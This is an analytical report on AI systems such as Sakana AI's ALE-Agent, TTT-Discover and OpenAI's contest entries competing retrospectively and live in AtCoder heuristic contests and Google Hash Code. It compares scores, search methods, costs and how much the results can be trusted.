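In January 2026, *KAPSO* (2026) reported an average of 1909, in the top 6.1%, for an agent called Leeroo. The 30-point lead over ALE-Agent is small, since a 300-point change in one of the ten contests would erase it, and the paper warns that results from so few contests are noisy. *KAPSO* calls its measure a final Elo rating, but the figure it gives for ALE-Agent is that system's average performance. ALE-Agent's rating on the same problems was 2222, so a reader who took the label literally would underestimate that rating by more than 300 points.

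In October, *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name developed at Huawei. The system keeps a population of programs and assigns AI workers to improve the most promising ones. After each batch, it examines what worked and can rewrite its own search methods, such as how it chooses which programs to develop. It beat the competing search systems on all ten problems of the lite set, and its average performance was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, one of those systems. On AHC026, where o4-mini-high's performance had been 1402, Organon's program would have placed first. AI systems have also done well in live contests, and Sakana AI's agent won AHC058.

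Organon's results are a good measure of the programs it produced, but a weaker measure of how the system would do under a contest's time limit. Ahmed and colleagues limited the number of programs Organon could try, and each try was a complete development task for one of its workers.

A Stanford lab has published results for 102 individual models on Imajuku and colleagues' problems, but they show only whether the judge accepted each program. In a heuristic contest, the judge accepts any valid answer, including one that would finish last. By this measure, o4-mini-high scores 0.98 and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 0.96.

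## AHC039: AI systems re-entering a finished contest

AHC039 was a four-hour AtCoder contest about fishing. Each test case is a map showing the positions of mackerel and sardines. A contestant's program has two seconds to draw a closed net around some of them. The net can have only horizontal and vertical edges, and its length and number of corners are limited. The program earns a point for each mackerel inside the net and loses one for each sardine.

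After the contest, researchers used four AI systems to write programs for it: Sakana AI's ALE-Agent and ShinkaEvolve, and two later systems, TTT-Discover and SimpleTES. The programs from TTT-Discover and SimpleTES scored slightly higher than the human winner's.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover and lists the scores of the top five people and the two Sakana AI systems. SimpleTES's score is less certain than the others because it comes from *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. Wizwand also lists TTT-Discover's score as five points lower than its developers do, but the difference would not change TTT-Discover's place.

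| Entry | Score | Difference from human winner | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | +0.09% | 1st |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | +0.01% | 1st |
| First human | 566,997 | – | 1st |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | −1.58% | 2nd |
| Second human | 557,212 | −1.73% | 2nd |
| Third human | 554,334 | −2.23% | 3rd |
| Fourth human | 552,933 | −2.48% | 4th |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | −2.88% | 5th |
| Fifth human | 549,746 | −3.04% | 5th |

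For each AI system, the place is the one it would have taken as the only addition to the human field.

### How the systems searched

| System | Starting program | Model | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to four hours |
| ShinkaEvolve | ALE-Agent's | Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 generations |
| TTT-Discover | ALE-Agent's | gpt-oss-120b | 25,600 programs |
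| SimpleTES | One supplied with the task | gpt-oss-20b | A fixed number of evaluations |

ALE-Agent is the only one of the four that started with only the problem. Its program would have come fifth, for a performance of 2880. The search method mattered a lot. The simplest version of the agent that Imajuku and colleagues tested reached a performance of only 1661 on this problem.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used their ShinkaEvolve system to try to improve that fifth-place program. The system keeps an archive of programs and repeatedly picks one to develop, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model then edits the program, rewrites it or combines it with another. The system discards near-copies, scores the other new programs on public test cases, and sends more requests to the language models whose changes have helped most.

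ALE-Agent's program used simulated annealing and a kd-tree, a data structure that sorts points into nested boxes. ShinkaEvolve changed the program to store the number of fish in each box, so it could check a net faster. ShinkaEvolve also added a move that finds a fish on the wrong side of the net and shifts the nearest edge to correct it. Lange and colleagues note that ShinkaEvolve often stayed close to the program it was given and warn that it may overfit to its starting point. ShinkaEvolve thus reached second place largely by refining a program that already ranked fifth.

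TTT-Discover started from the same program but used a different kind of search. It trains the language model on the contest problem itself, in 50 rounds:

1. The system chooses eight programs from those it has found so far.
2. The model writes 64 new versions of each, or 512 in all.
3. The system scores them on test cases made with AtCoder's public generator.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts like the best ones become more likely.

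In step 1, the system gives each earlier program s a priority of

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score among programs written directly from s, or the score of s if the system has not yet built on it. P(s) is larger for programs that rank higher, n(s) counts how often the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any program, and c is a constant. The system favors a strong program early, then lowers its priority unless the programs written from it score well.

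The training in step 4 also favors the highest scores. An attempt with score R gets the weight e^(βR), divided by the average of e^(βR) over all attempts from the same starting program. Attempts with a weight above 1 become more likely. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.06, 0.47 and 3.46, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. A method that compared each score with the average of 1.5 would also make the second best more likely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted one excellent program and did not mind if most attempts were poor.

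They estimate that a run costs about $500. They assume an average of 16,000 generated tokens per attempt, or about 410 million tokens per run. The winning program differs considerably from ALE-Agent's. It collects promising rectangles, joins some of them into a connected shape, and uses simulated annealing to add, remove, stretch and slide rectangles.

SimpleTES does not retrain its model. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) present it in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* as a way to make good use of a fixed budget of evaluations. According to WILL's *SimpleTES*, the system's code repository, that budget is roughly C × L × K, where C is the number of separate lines of search, L is the number of steps in each, and K is the number of candidates it tries at each step before keeping the best. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a secondary account, puts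 the budget at 100 evaluation runs per task, which would allow, for example, five lines of five steps with four candidates per step. If that figure applies to AHC039, SimpleTES needed far fewer attempts than TTT-Discover, although the comparison also depends on how good its starting program was.

### Small margins and large jumps in rank

TTT-Discover scored 65 points more than the human winner, or 65 fish across all the hidden maps combined. The human winner beat the runner-up by 9,785 points, or 1.8%, a margin 150 times as large.

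How far a higher score moves a contestant up the ranking depends on how close the scores above are. A 1% higher score would have moved the fourth-place contestant to second and the fifth-place contestant to third. The same gain would have left the runner-up in second, because the gap to first place was too wide.

The AI systems' results show the same effect. ShinkaEvolve added 7,379 points to ALE-Agent's score and gained three places. TTT-Discover scored 9,036 points more than ShinkaEvolve and gained one place. With 66 fewer points, it would have tied ShinkaEvolve's second place and AtCoder performance, despite scoring almost 9,000 points more.

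TTT-Discover's lead of 65 points is also small compared with the variation between runs of a single program, whose score can depend on random choices and on the speed of the machine. When Ahmed and colleagues evaluated ALE-Agent's program three times, its average performance was 2847, below the 2880 that corresponds to fifth place. At least one of those runs must have scored below the fifth-placed person, and so more than 900 points below the program's score in the table. Slower computers may account for some of that loss, but it is about 14 times TTT-Discover's lead. A second run of TTT-Discover's program or of the human winner's could well reverse their order, so it is safer to call the two programs equally good on this problem.

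### What "would have placed first" leaves out

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their program would have won if they had submitted it during the contest. They have good grounds for this as a claim about the program. They chose it using local test cases, then submitted it to AtCoder's judging system, which scored it on the official hidden cases under the original time and memory limits. The submission is public. Picking the best of 25,600 programs inflates the score only on the cases used for picking, and the hidden cases played no part in the choice. Lange and colleagues also used public cases for the search and separate private ones for the final score.

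The claim is much weaker if it is about how the AI system would have done as a contestant, because TTT-Discover made the program under conditions that no contestant had.

TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts, more than 2,000 times the dozen revisions that Sakana AI estimates a person makes in a contest. To test whether the number of attempts alone explains their result, Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew 25,600 independent programs from the same model, without retraining it or building on earlier attempts. The best scored 554,171, which is 2.3% below TTT-Discover and would have placed fourth among the human contestants. The number of attempts therefore does not by itself account for TTT-Discover's first place.

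That control probably also benefited from ALE-Agent's program. On AHC058, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues started from scratch, the same number of independent attempts produced a score 8.9% below the human winner's. The full TTT-Discover system still beat that winner by 0.09%. This is their best evidence that the method does not need a strong starting program, though it comes from a different problem.

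ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover did not run under the contest's four-hour limit. Their developers limited the number of generations and training rounds instead, and both systems started from a program that ALE-Agent had already spent time on. Imajuku and colleagues stopped ALE-Agent within four hours, so its fifth place is the closest of these results to what an AI system might have achieved during the contest. But ALE-Agent also ran after the contest had ended, and later models may have been trained on solutions that people have since published.

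Selective publication is harder to correct for. Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on ten contests, where it improved ALE-Agent's programs by about 2.3% on average, and they highlighted AHC039 for its second-place result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then chose AHC039 because of that result. ALE-Agent's performance there was already about 1,000 points above its average for the ten problems. AHC039 therefore became a standard test partly because AI systems had done well on it, and results on it are weak evidence of how they would place in a randomly chosen contest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues guard against one form of selection by reporting every problem they attempted, but only two of those were AtCoder contests.

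Repeated searches can also produce quite different results. When Ahmed and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on AHC039, the chosen program had an average performance of 2880, equivalent to fifth place, whereas Lange and colleagues had reported 3140, equivalent to second. The setups may have differed, so luck may not explain the whole gap. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that two much simpler methods each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems when all three could write 50 programs per problem. One of the simpler methods did badly on AHC039, though this may have been an outlier, so a ranking of AI systems based on this contest alone could differ from one based on all ten problems.

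*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that SimpleTES's score on another contest, AHC058, is the highest of ten independent submissions, which is direct evidence of selection. People in short contests may do the same, but this selection makes a narrow lead over an AI system that submitted once less meaningful.

Finally, the people on the old leaderboard cannot respond to new AI scores. During the contest, someone leading by 1.8% had less reason to try a risky change than someone who could see a rival 65 points ahead. Contestants' later improvements do not count, whereas AI developers can keep trying. On AHC058, the human winner's score has stayed at 847.7 million, while retrospective AI scores rose during 2026 from 848.4 million (TTT-Discover) to 849.3 million (SimpleTES) and then 850.1 million (Guidance-TTT, built by Jiang and colleagues).

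## Sakana AI's agent in live AtCoder contests

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won AHC058, a four-hour AtCoder contest, competing live against about 800 people. An earlier version of the agent produced the retrospective entry that would have placed fifth in AHC039. Sakana AI has also entered ALE-Agent in other live contests, with results that included 21st and 154th place, and has tested it on the ten past problems in ALE-Bench's lite set. Because the agent has both live and retrospective results, the live ones can be used to check the retrospective estimate.

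### How the agent searches

ALE-Agent combines a language model with a search procedure that decides which program the model should work on next. The version that Imajuku and colleagues tested on the lite set used Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several first programs from scratch.
2. The agent runs each program on 50 test cases. It favors programs that give valid answers on more of the cases and, among those, programs with better scores.
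3. It picks the most promising program that it has not yet built on and sends the model 30 requests at once to improve it.
4. Each request opens a conversation of three turns, in which the model plans a change, writes a new version and revises it after seeing the test results. The agent keeps the best of the three versions.
5. The agent returns to step 2 with the new programs added. It never builds on the same program twice, which makes it less likely to get stuck on one idea.

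Each request also includes expert advice, drawn at random from four prepared hints. Two are about simulated annealing, specifically how to represent a solution and which random changes to try. The third is to use beam search, which builds a solution step by step while keeping several of the best partial solutions. The fourth is to use faster algorithms and data structures.

Sending 30 requests at once saves time because the model can take minutes to answer, while testing a program takes about ten seconds. In four hours the agent wrote roughly 1,000 programs per problem, at a cost of about $100. At 90 versions per round, that is about eleven rounds, so the search was much wider than deep.

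### What the wider search added

The agent's average performance on the lite set was 1879, in the top 6.8% of people. Imajuku and colleagues also ran two simpler versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. The basic version improved a single program at a time without hints. The second added the hints and the three-turn conversations but still followed a single line of development.

| Version | Short contests | Long contests | All ten | Cost per problem |
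|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1121 | 1213 | 1167 | $7.64 |
| With hints | 1448 | 1079 | 1264 | $11.12 |
| With hints and wide search | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 | $100.33 |

The wide search accounts for 615 of the 712 points gained. Imajuku and colleagues ran each version only once, but this gain looks reliable because widening the search improved performance on all ten problems. The evidence for the hints is weaker, since adding them raised performance on six problems and lowered it on four.

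The comparison doesn't show that breadth itself helped. Judging by the cost per response, the wide version made about eleven times as many requests as the version with hints alone. A narrow search with as many requests might have closed some of the gap, but Imajuku and colleagues did not test one.

### First live entries: AHC046 and AHC047

Sakana AI entered the agent in live contests with AtCoder's permission, under the account name "fishylene". In AHC046, an unfinished version searched without the expert hints. It ran two searches in parallel, each aiming for 50 new programs at a time, and checked every five minutes whether its best program had improved, submitting it if so. It came 154th, in the top 16%, with a performance of 1915.

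Imajuku and colleagues later ran the narrow version with hints on the same problem, and its performance was only 737. This entry, which used wide search without hints, did far better, although one problem is weak evidence about the value of hints.

In AHC047, held on 18 May 2025, the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people, in the top 2%. Sakana AI traces its progress through the programs it submitted. The agent began estimating scores with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, which was much faster than calculating them in full. It also gave simulated annealing a larger and more varied set of changes to try, which helped it climb from 82nd place during the contest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's ALE AI agent cracks the top 21* reports that its score rose from 4.9 million to 6.2 million.

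Sakana AI also described the agent's weaknesses at that time. The agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its programs would run, and kept polishing parts of a program that hardly affected the score. It was also weak on problems that call for experiments, in which a contestant watches how a program behaves and uses that to design the next version.

### The win in AHC058

AHC058 resembles an idle game, in which players buy machines that make more machines. It has ten kinds of machine, each with four levels. Machines at the lowest level produce apples, and those at each higher level produce machines of the level below. A contestant's program can strengthen one machine per turn for 500 turns, and aims to finish with as many apples as possible. Costs differ greatly between kinds, so the main decisions are which kind to spend most on and when to switch to it.

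According to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, and its first submission took the lead. It then traded places with yosupo, the eventual runner-up. About two and a half hours into the contest, it moved back into first and stayed there.

Sakana AI writes that its agent outperformed 804 human participants, which makes 805 entrants in all, although the "804 Participants" in its headline could include the agent. Not all of the entrants were strong. Hiroomi Nochide (AtCoder handle itigo), who wrote the problem, published the intended solutions with their scores and the places they would have taken. The simplest takes about two rules to describe and would have come 680th, ahead of more than 100 entrants.

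The table combines the solutions from itigo's *AHC 058 解説* (2025) with the top two scores from Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)*.

| Solution | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent | 848.4 million | 1st |
| yosupo | 847.7 million | 2nd |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846.3 million | 5th |
| Beam search | 844.0 million | 10th |
| Strong greedy method, then annealing | 843.1 million | 12th |
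| Strong greedy method | 831.4 million | 31st |
| Annealing alone | 828.0 million | 46th |
| Simple greedy method | 454.9 million | 680th |

A greedy method makes whichever purchase looks best at the moment. Nochide's strong version tries every kind of machine as the final target, buys what it needs to reach that target as fast as possible, and then invests in nothing else. Annealing, by contrast, is good at timing purchases but poor at choosing the kind of machine, because small changes rarely turn a plan built on cheap machines into one built on expensive ones. The intended solutions therefore settle the broad plan first and then refine it with annealing.

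ALE-Agent also began with a greedy method and finished with annealing, but its annealing could still change the broad plan. It could make small changes, such as swapping two purchases, and three kinds of large change that rebuilt much of the plan with greedy methods. Sakana AI's analysis found that the large changes contributed a great deal to the score. The initial greedy method also gave value to machines that were not yet running, an unusual feature that the agent called "virtual power". The agent sped up its simulation of the game with mathematical shortcuts and precomputed tables, so that annealing could try more plans in the time allowed.

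Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that the program written by yosupo, the best human contestant, also used large changes to escape from poor plans. He attributed the agent's advantage to the greater variety of greedy methods it used to rebuild plans. In earlier contests, he added, the agent had usually chosen methods the problem's author expected and had placed well by implementing and tuning them better than others. This time, he said, it went beyond the author's expectations.

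Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models, because a good greedy method requires insight gained from experiments. The agent's logs contained no such insight, and Nochide judged that people had still done better on the greedy part. The annealing surprised Nochide, however. The agent had found it after trying a vast number of variations.

Both comments come from Sakana AI's own announcement, which includes no comment from yosupo. Iwata co-authored the ALE-Bench paper, and Nochide works for Algo Artis, the company that hosted the contest. Still, their technical points fit the published scores. The agent beat the best intended solution by 0.24%, a clear margin in such a close field, but it beat yosupo by only 0.08%, about the same as yosupo's lead over the next person.

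### What live competition rules out

The AHC058 problem was new to everyone when the contest began, so neither the agent nor its models could have seen solutions to it. Sakana AI also had to commit to the contest before knowing how the agent would do, and the agent had one four-hour run.

The agent did not get extra tries at the hidden test cases either. AtCoder made contestants wait five minutes between submissions in both AHC057 and AHC059. If the rule also applied in AHC058, the agent could make at most 25 submissions in the two hours it used, about half as many as a person could make in four.

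Human rivals could also respond to the agent. Once it appeared at the top of the live leaderboard, yosupo could see the score to beat and briefly retook the lead.

The agent still had more computing power than the human contestants. During the contest it made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute. The total cost was about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 in model fees. AtCoder's rules barred human contestants from automating trial and error in this way. First place therefore shows what the agent could produce in four hours with far more attempts than any person could make.

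In slides for an August 2025 talk, *W&B Meetup #24 in Tokyo*, Imajuku (2025) said that one of the agent's weaknesses was needing overwhelmingly more attempts than a person to improve a score. But making many attempts is not enough to win. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' control run on this problem, the best of 25,600 independent programs scored well below annealing alone. That run used a weaker model than the two behind ALE-Agent, so the gap reflects the models as well as the search.

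By December the agent also had a new way of learning from its attempts. It wrote several programs at once, summarized the lessons from their results and applied them in the next round. In one summary it compared the growth of the machines to compound interest. Sakana AI thinks this mechanism, the number of calls and the expert knowledge were all important, but has not established how much each contributed.

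### The win within the agent's live record

A company that enters many contests can draw attention mainly to its best result. Sakana AI had entered its agent regularly since AHC046 and says it often ranked high, but AHC058 was the agent's first win. After that contest, Sakana AI calculated a virtual rating of 2592 for the agent, which would put it 66th among AtCoder's active users. The company also says AI does not always match the best people.

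This rating is hard to interpret because AtCoder's formula favors entrants with uneven results but holds down the ratings of those with few results. Only 13 numbered contests took place from AHC046 to AHC058, whereas people rated between 2500 and 2600 had entered 31 on average when Imajuku and colleagues compiled their figures. The rating suggests that AHC058 was not an isolated success, but it provides little evidence of how the agent does in a typical contest.

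### Live results against the retrospective estimate

All three live placements came from four-hour contests, so they are best compared with the agent's retrospective average of 2285 on short problems. The overall average of 1879 includes five long contests, where the agent did much worse.

AHC046 allows the most direct comparison because the agent has attempted it both live and retrospectively. Its performance was 1915 live and 2153 retrospectively. Published solutions can't explain the difference, since the Gemini model used in the retrospective run dates from March 2025 and the contest took place in April. However, the retrospective run used a later version of the agent that had the expert hints, and its developers had already seen how the earlier version did on this problem. Luck could also account for much of the 238-point difference, since there was only one run of each kind.

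AtCoder's equation gives a minimum performance for AHC047. The expected number of people ahead of an entrant can shrink at most sixfold for every 400 points of performance, so 21st place would be worth at least 2360 in a field as strong as AHC046's, where 154th place was worth 1915. The retrospective average of 2285 lies between the two live results from spring 2025, which suggests that ALE-Bench gave a reasonable estimate of how the agent would do in short contests. It was less informative about how much the results would vary between contests, although performance on the five short problems already ranged from 1965 to 2880.

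The win in AHC058 does not test that estimate, because the agent had newer models, a new learning mechanism and about 13 times the budget per problem. It is better evidence about TTT-Discover's retrospective result on the same contest. TTT-Discover reached its score after the contest, without a four-hour limit, and that score is only 0.005% higher than ALE-Agent's live score.

None of these live results measures the agent's performance on long problems, where its average was a weak 1474. After the win, Sakana AI still listed matching top experts on multi-day tasks as a future goal.

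## OpenAI's entries in the AtCoder World Tour Finals

Each year AtCoder invites about a dozen of its best contestants to Tokyo for the World Tour Finals. Contestants in the heuristic division spend the whole contest on one optimization problem. OpenAI entered an AI system in that division in July 2025 and came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. It entered again in July 2026 and came first. Both entries competed live, as ALE-Agent did when it won AHC058, but they faced a much smaller and much stronger field than ALE-Agent did.

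### The ten-hour final of 2025

The 2025 final ran from 9:00 to 19:00 on 16 July, with a problem that AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists as "Group Commands and Wall Planning". The journalist 홍 (2026) describes the task in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*. A contestant's program must move robots on a grid to their individual destinations with as few commands as possible. It can command one robot or a whole group at a time. Before the robots move, it can add walls and assign robots to groups. Robots can block one another, so a command that helps one may hold up others.

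Dębiak thought a program that planned groups, routes and walls in full detail would take more than ten hours to write. He put the robots in a single group, sent it along a fixed route and improved the result by changing the walls. A wall stops the robots it blocks while the others move on, so one series of commands can take robots to different places. At the end, his program moved any stragglers individually. He prefers simple methods because he can test and change them quickly and loses less time if the idea is wrong.

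Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's model scored 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). His score was 9.5% higher. AtCoder converted command counts into points, giving more points for fewer commands, so his robots didn't necessarily need 9.5% fewer commands.

The contest was closer than it looks from the final scores. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model led for most of the ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead, caught up again and fell behind Dębiak at the last moment.

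Sources disagree on whether 11 or 12 people competed. AtCoder (2025) named 12 finalists, and Understanding AI writes that Dębiak beat 11 other people. But the University of Warsaw (2025), where Dębiak studied, counts 11 participants, and heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) places the model second of twelve, ahead of ten people. Both of these accounts fit a field of 11 people and one AI system. AtCoder published standings with and without OpenAI, so terry_u16, the second-highest-placed person, is still the official runner-up.

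### The two-day final of 2026

The 2026 final also had one problem but lasted two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* barred submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 8:00 on the second. The ranking during the contest was provisional and, as in AtCoder's long contests, tests on new inputs decided the final order.

The organizers chose a problem designed to help people do well, according to Understanding AI, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak, who was not among that year's finalists, wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors". He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The next day, OpenAI also won the algorithm division, whose problems have exact answers.

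| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 hours | Two days, with a ten-hour stop to submissions overnight |
| Wait between submissions | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Human finalists | 11 or 12 | 12 |
| First prize | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen, plus 600,000 for also beating the AI |
| OpenAI's model | Comparable to o3 | Comparable to GPT-5.6 |
| AI's computing power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
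| OpenAI's place | 2nd | 1st |

The 2026 win is more convincing because the choice of problem should have worked against the AI. The extra day probably also worked against it, since the AI systems that Imajuku and colleagues tested did relatively worse in long contests, and Liu and colleagues found that the best people gained more from extra time than two recent agents did.

However, the overnight stop may have favored the AI. The published rule bars submissions but not work, so a system that doesn't sleep could have continued testing programs for ten hours, unless the organizers had agreed otherwise with OpenAI. Finalists who told AtCoder how long they usually sleep reported six to ten hours.

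### Equal machines, unequal computing power

According to heise, all participants in 2025 worked on identical hardware that AtCoder provided. This makes the comparison between finished programs fair. But the model that wrote OpenAI's programs can hardly have run on that hardware, because large language models run on specialized computers in data centers.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how its systems worked. The 2025 model ran for ten hours without human help. OpenAI did not name it, but heise describes it as specially adapted and comparable to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released that year.

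Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, gave a few details about the 2026 system during the livestream of the algorithm division. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computing power during the contest, and that it had no internet access. The system in the heuristic division was probably similar, but Minaiev was not speaking specifically about that contest.

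Neither year's description includes the number of programs the system wrote, the number of processors it used or the cost. Sakana AI disclosed its agent's model calls and its cost of about $1,300 in AHC058. OpenAI's system could have cost a similar amount or far more, because the standings don't account for cost. The five-minute wait between submissions limited every entrant to about 120 in the 2025 final, but it didn't limit how many programs they could write and test privately in between.

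The 2026 result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could produce a better program in two days than any of the finalists. It provides no evidence about whether the system would still win on a budget like ALE-Agent's, or how much of the improvement since 2025 came from a better model rather than more computing power.

### Why second of twelve is not a percentile

Finalists had to qualify through a year of contests, whereas anyone could enter AHC047. Comparing percentages alone therefore undervalues OpenAI's second place out of twelve (the top 17%) relative to ALE-Agent's place in the top 2% in AHC047.

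AtCoder chose the 2025 finalists from its 2024 GP30 table, which counted points that contestants earned over the year in contests including AHC032, a regular heuristic contest. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists the 12 finalists of 2026 with ratings from 2904 to 3332 and an average of about 3155. The lowest of these ratings is 312 points above ALE-Agent's virtual rating of 2592.

Finishing ahead of ten people of this standard implies a place near the top of AtCoder's wider field. But the result can't be converted to an exact percentile, because nobody else attempted the problem under contest conditions. AtCoder (2025) announced that there would be no open contest alongside the final. The final also didn't count toward ratings, so the model received no official performance rating.

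A small elite field also measures only a narrow range of skill. Entrants who normally place 200th and 800th in regular contests would both probably finish last. A system slightly better than the best finalist and one vastly better would both finish first. Dębiak's rough guess of a few more days therefore adds a lot to the fact that OpenAI came first in 2026.

The rating equation from AtCoder's regular contests can show how uncertain a single placement is. Under that equation, someone 400 points stronger than an opponent finishes ahead six times out of seven. If an AI system faces 11 equally strong people, the ranking can be modeled as a lottery. Each person gets one ticket, and the AI gets one if it is as strong as they are, six if it is 400 points stronger, and 36 if it is 800 points stronger. The first draw decides first place. The winner's tickets are then removed, and the next draw decides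 second place, and so on.

| AI's strength relative to the finalists | Chance of first place | Chance of second place |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points weaker | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Equal | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 400 points stronger | 35% | 24% |
| 800 points stronger | 77% | 18% |

A system much weaker than the finalists is therefore unlikely to come second. But a system 400 points stronger than the finalists is only about three times as likely to come second as one equal to them, so the 2025 result does little to distinguish between the two. A single first place would also leave a lot of doubt about whether a system was stronger than the finalists, since an equal system would win one final in twelve.

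### How much depends on one problem

The lottery assumes that an entrant is equally strong on every problem, but a problem can suit some finalists and leave others without a workable idea. Several finalists told AtCoder how they had done in the 2025 final. The table compares those results with the same finalists' ranks in the GP30 table used for the 2026 final. GP30 combines many contests, so its ranks should depend less on any one problem.

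| Finalist | 2025 final, people only | GP30 rank for the 2026 final |
|---|---|---|
| terry_u16 | 2nd | 9th |
| nikaj | 3rd | 5th |
| montplusa | 5th | 6th |
| Shun_PI | Struggled, by his own account | 3rd |

Shun_PI's results varied most. He came second in an earlier on-site final, HACK TO THE FUTURE 2023. In the 2025 World Tour Final, he couldn't find a good approach, yet he later ranked third in GP30, six places above the person who came second in that final. Four people are too few to calculate how much ranks usually change, and some of the differences may reflect real changes in skill. Still, the comparison suggests that a finalist's place in one final is a poor guide to their place over a year.

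AI systems' results can vary just as widely, as ALE-Agent's did on the short problems of ALE-Bench. If the results of OpenAI's 2025 model varied as much, a different problem could easily have put it first or in the bottom half.

The field also changed between the two finals, with only eight of the 12 people listed in 2025 on the 2026 list. Dębiak was missing, as was whoever ranked first in GP30, since the list starts with second place. OpenAI's rise from second to first therefore coincided with a new system, a new problem, a longer contest and a partly new field. The improvement is clear mainly because OpenAI won by so much in 2026 that a different finalist or two would probably not have reversed the result.

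### The sponsor and the competing interpretations

OpenAI sponsored both finals, so it had a commercial interest in the event as well as an entry. More detail about its computing power would therefore be useful, but the results are fairly well protected against bias. AtCoder set the problems and scored the programs. It also announced the "Humans vs AI" match before the 2025 contest, so OpenAI could not have hidden a poor result.

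OpenAI called its second place in 2025 a milestone and the first known top-three finish by an AI model in a leading programming and mathematics competition. The rank is accurate, but "top three" means less in a field of twelve than in an open contest, unless readers know how the twelve qualified.

Dębiak had earlier helped OpenAI build a system that plays the video game *Dota 2*. "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" he wrote after winning the contest. 홍 reports that Dębiak, in a later analysis, warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest and said one of the AI's strengths was its ability to try many changes at once.

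AtCoder then named a 2026 prize after Dębiak's phrase. The "Humanity Prevails Award" offered 600,000 yen to a participant who beat the AI and came first. Nobody in the heuristic division earned it, and at the closing ceremony the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead, one for each division.

Understanding AI calls the 2026 finals probably the last realistic chance for people to win a programming competition against the best AI systems. The size of OpenAI's win supports that view for contests of a day or two. The evidence is weaker for longer contests, since the best people eventually overtook Codex in Liu and colleagues' test on AHC014. That result fits Dębiak's guess that the finalists could have caught up with a few more days. In the AHC014 test, Codex used a model of about the same generation as OpenAI's 2026 entry, though probably with a different scaffold and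 less computing power.

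## Google Hash Code: AI-assisted solutions against past human teams

Hash Code was a yearly programming contest in which teams of two to four people had four hours to work on one optimization problem. Google started it in 2014 and closed it in 2023. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) reports retrospective entries in the contest's eight online qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. People wrote most of each program, and an AI system called FunSearch developed one crucial function. The entries scored in the top 1% of teams in all eight rounds and beat the best human team in five.

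This was an early result. In November 2024, no AI system had a reported rating above 1,900 on Codeforces, where the strongest person had passed 4,000. Veličković and his colleagues at Google DeepMind expected faster progress in optimization contests, because an imperfect answer still earns points and even the best people don't know the optimal one. The abstract of a later talk, MERL's *Petar Veličković presents talk titled Amplifying Human Performance in Combinatorial Competitive Programming* (2025), calls the work the first known AI-assisted top-tier result in competitive programming.

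### Published inputs

At the start of a Hash Code round, every team received the same input files. Teams uploaded their answers, and Google's judging system scored them without running the teams' programs. A team could so let a program run for hours, or write a different program for each file. In AtCoder's contests, by contrast, a program has to produce a good answer within seconds on inputs its author has never seen.

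In the 2020 round, teams could gain a lot by studying the input files. They had to decide which libraries to sign up for book scanning, in what order, and which books each should scan before a deadline. *How to crack HashCode competition with some engineering skills* (2020), written by someone who tested the problem for the organizers, explains how the files differed. In one, the libraries could scan so many books a day that their order didn't matter. This reduced the task to a standard problem, and a general-purpose solver given a good first answer found the best possible one in 20 seconds.

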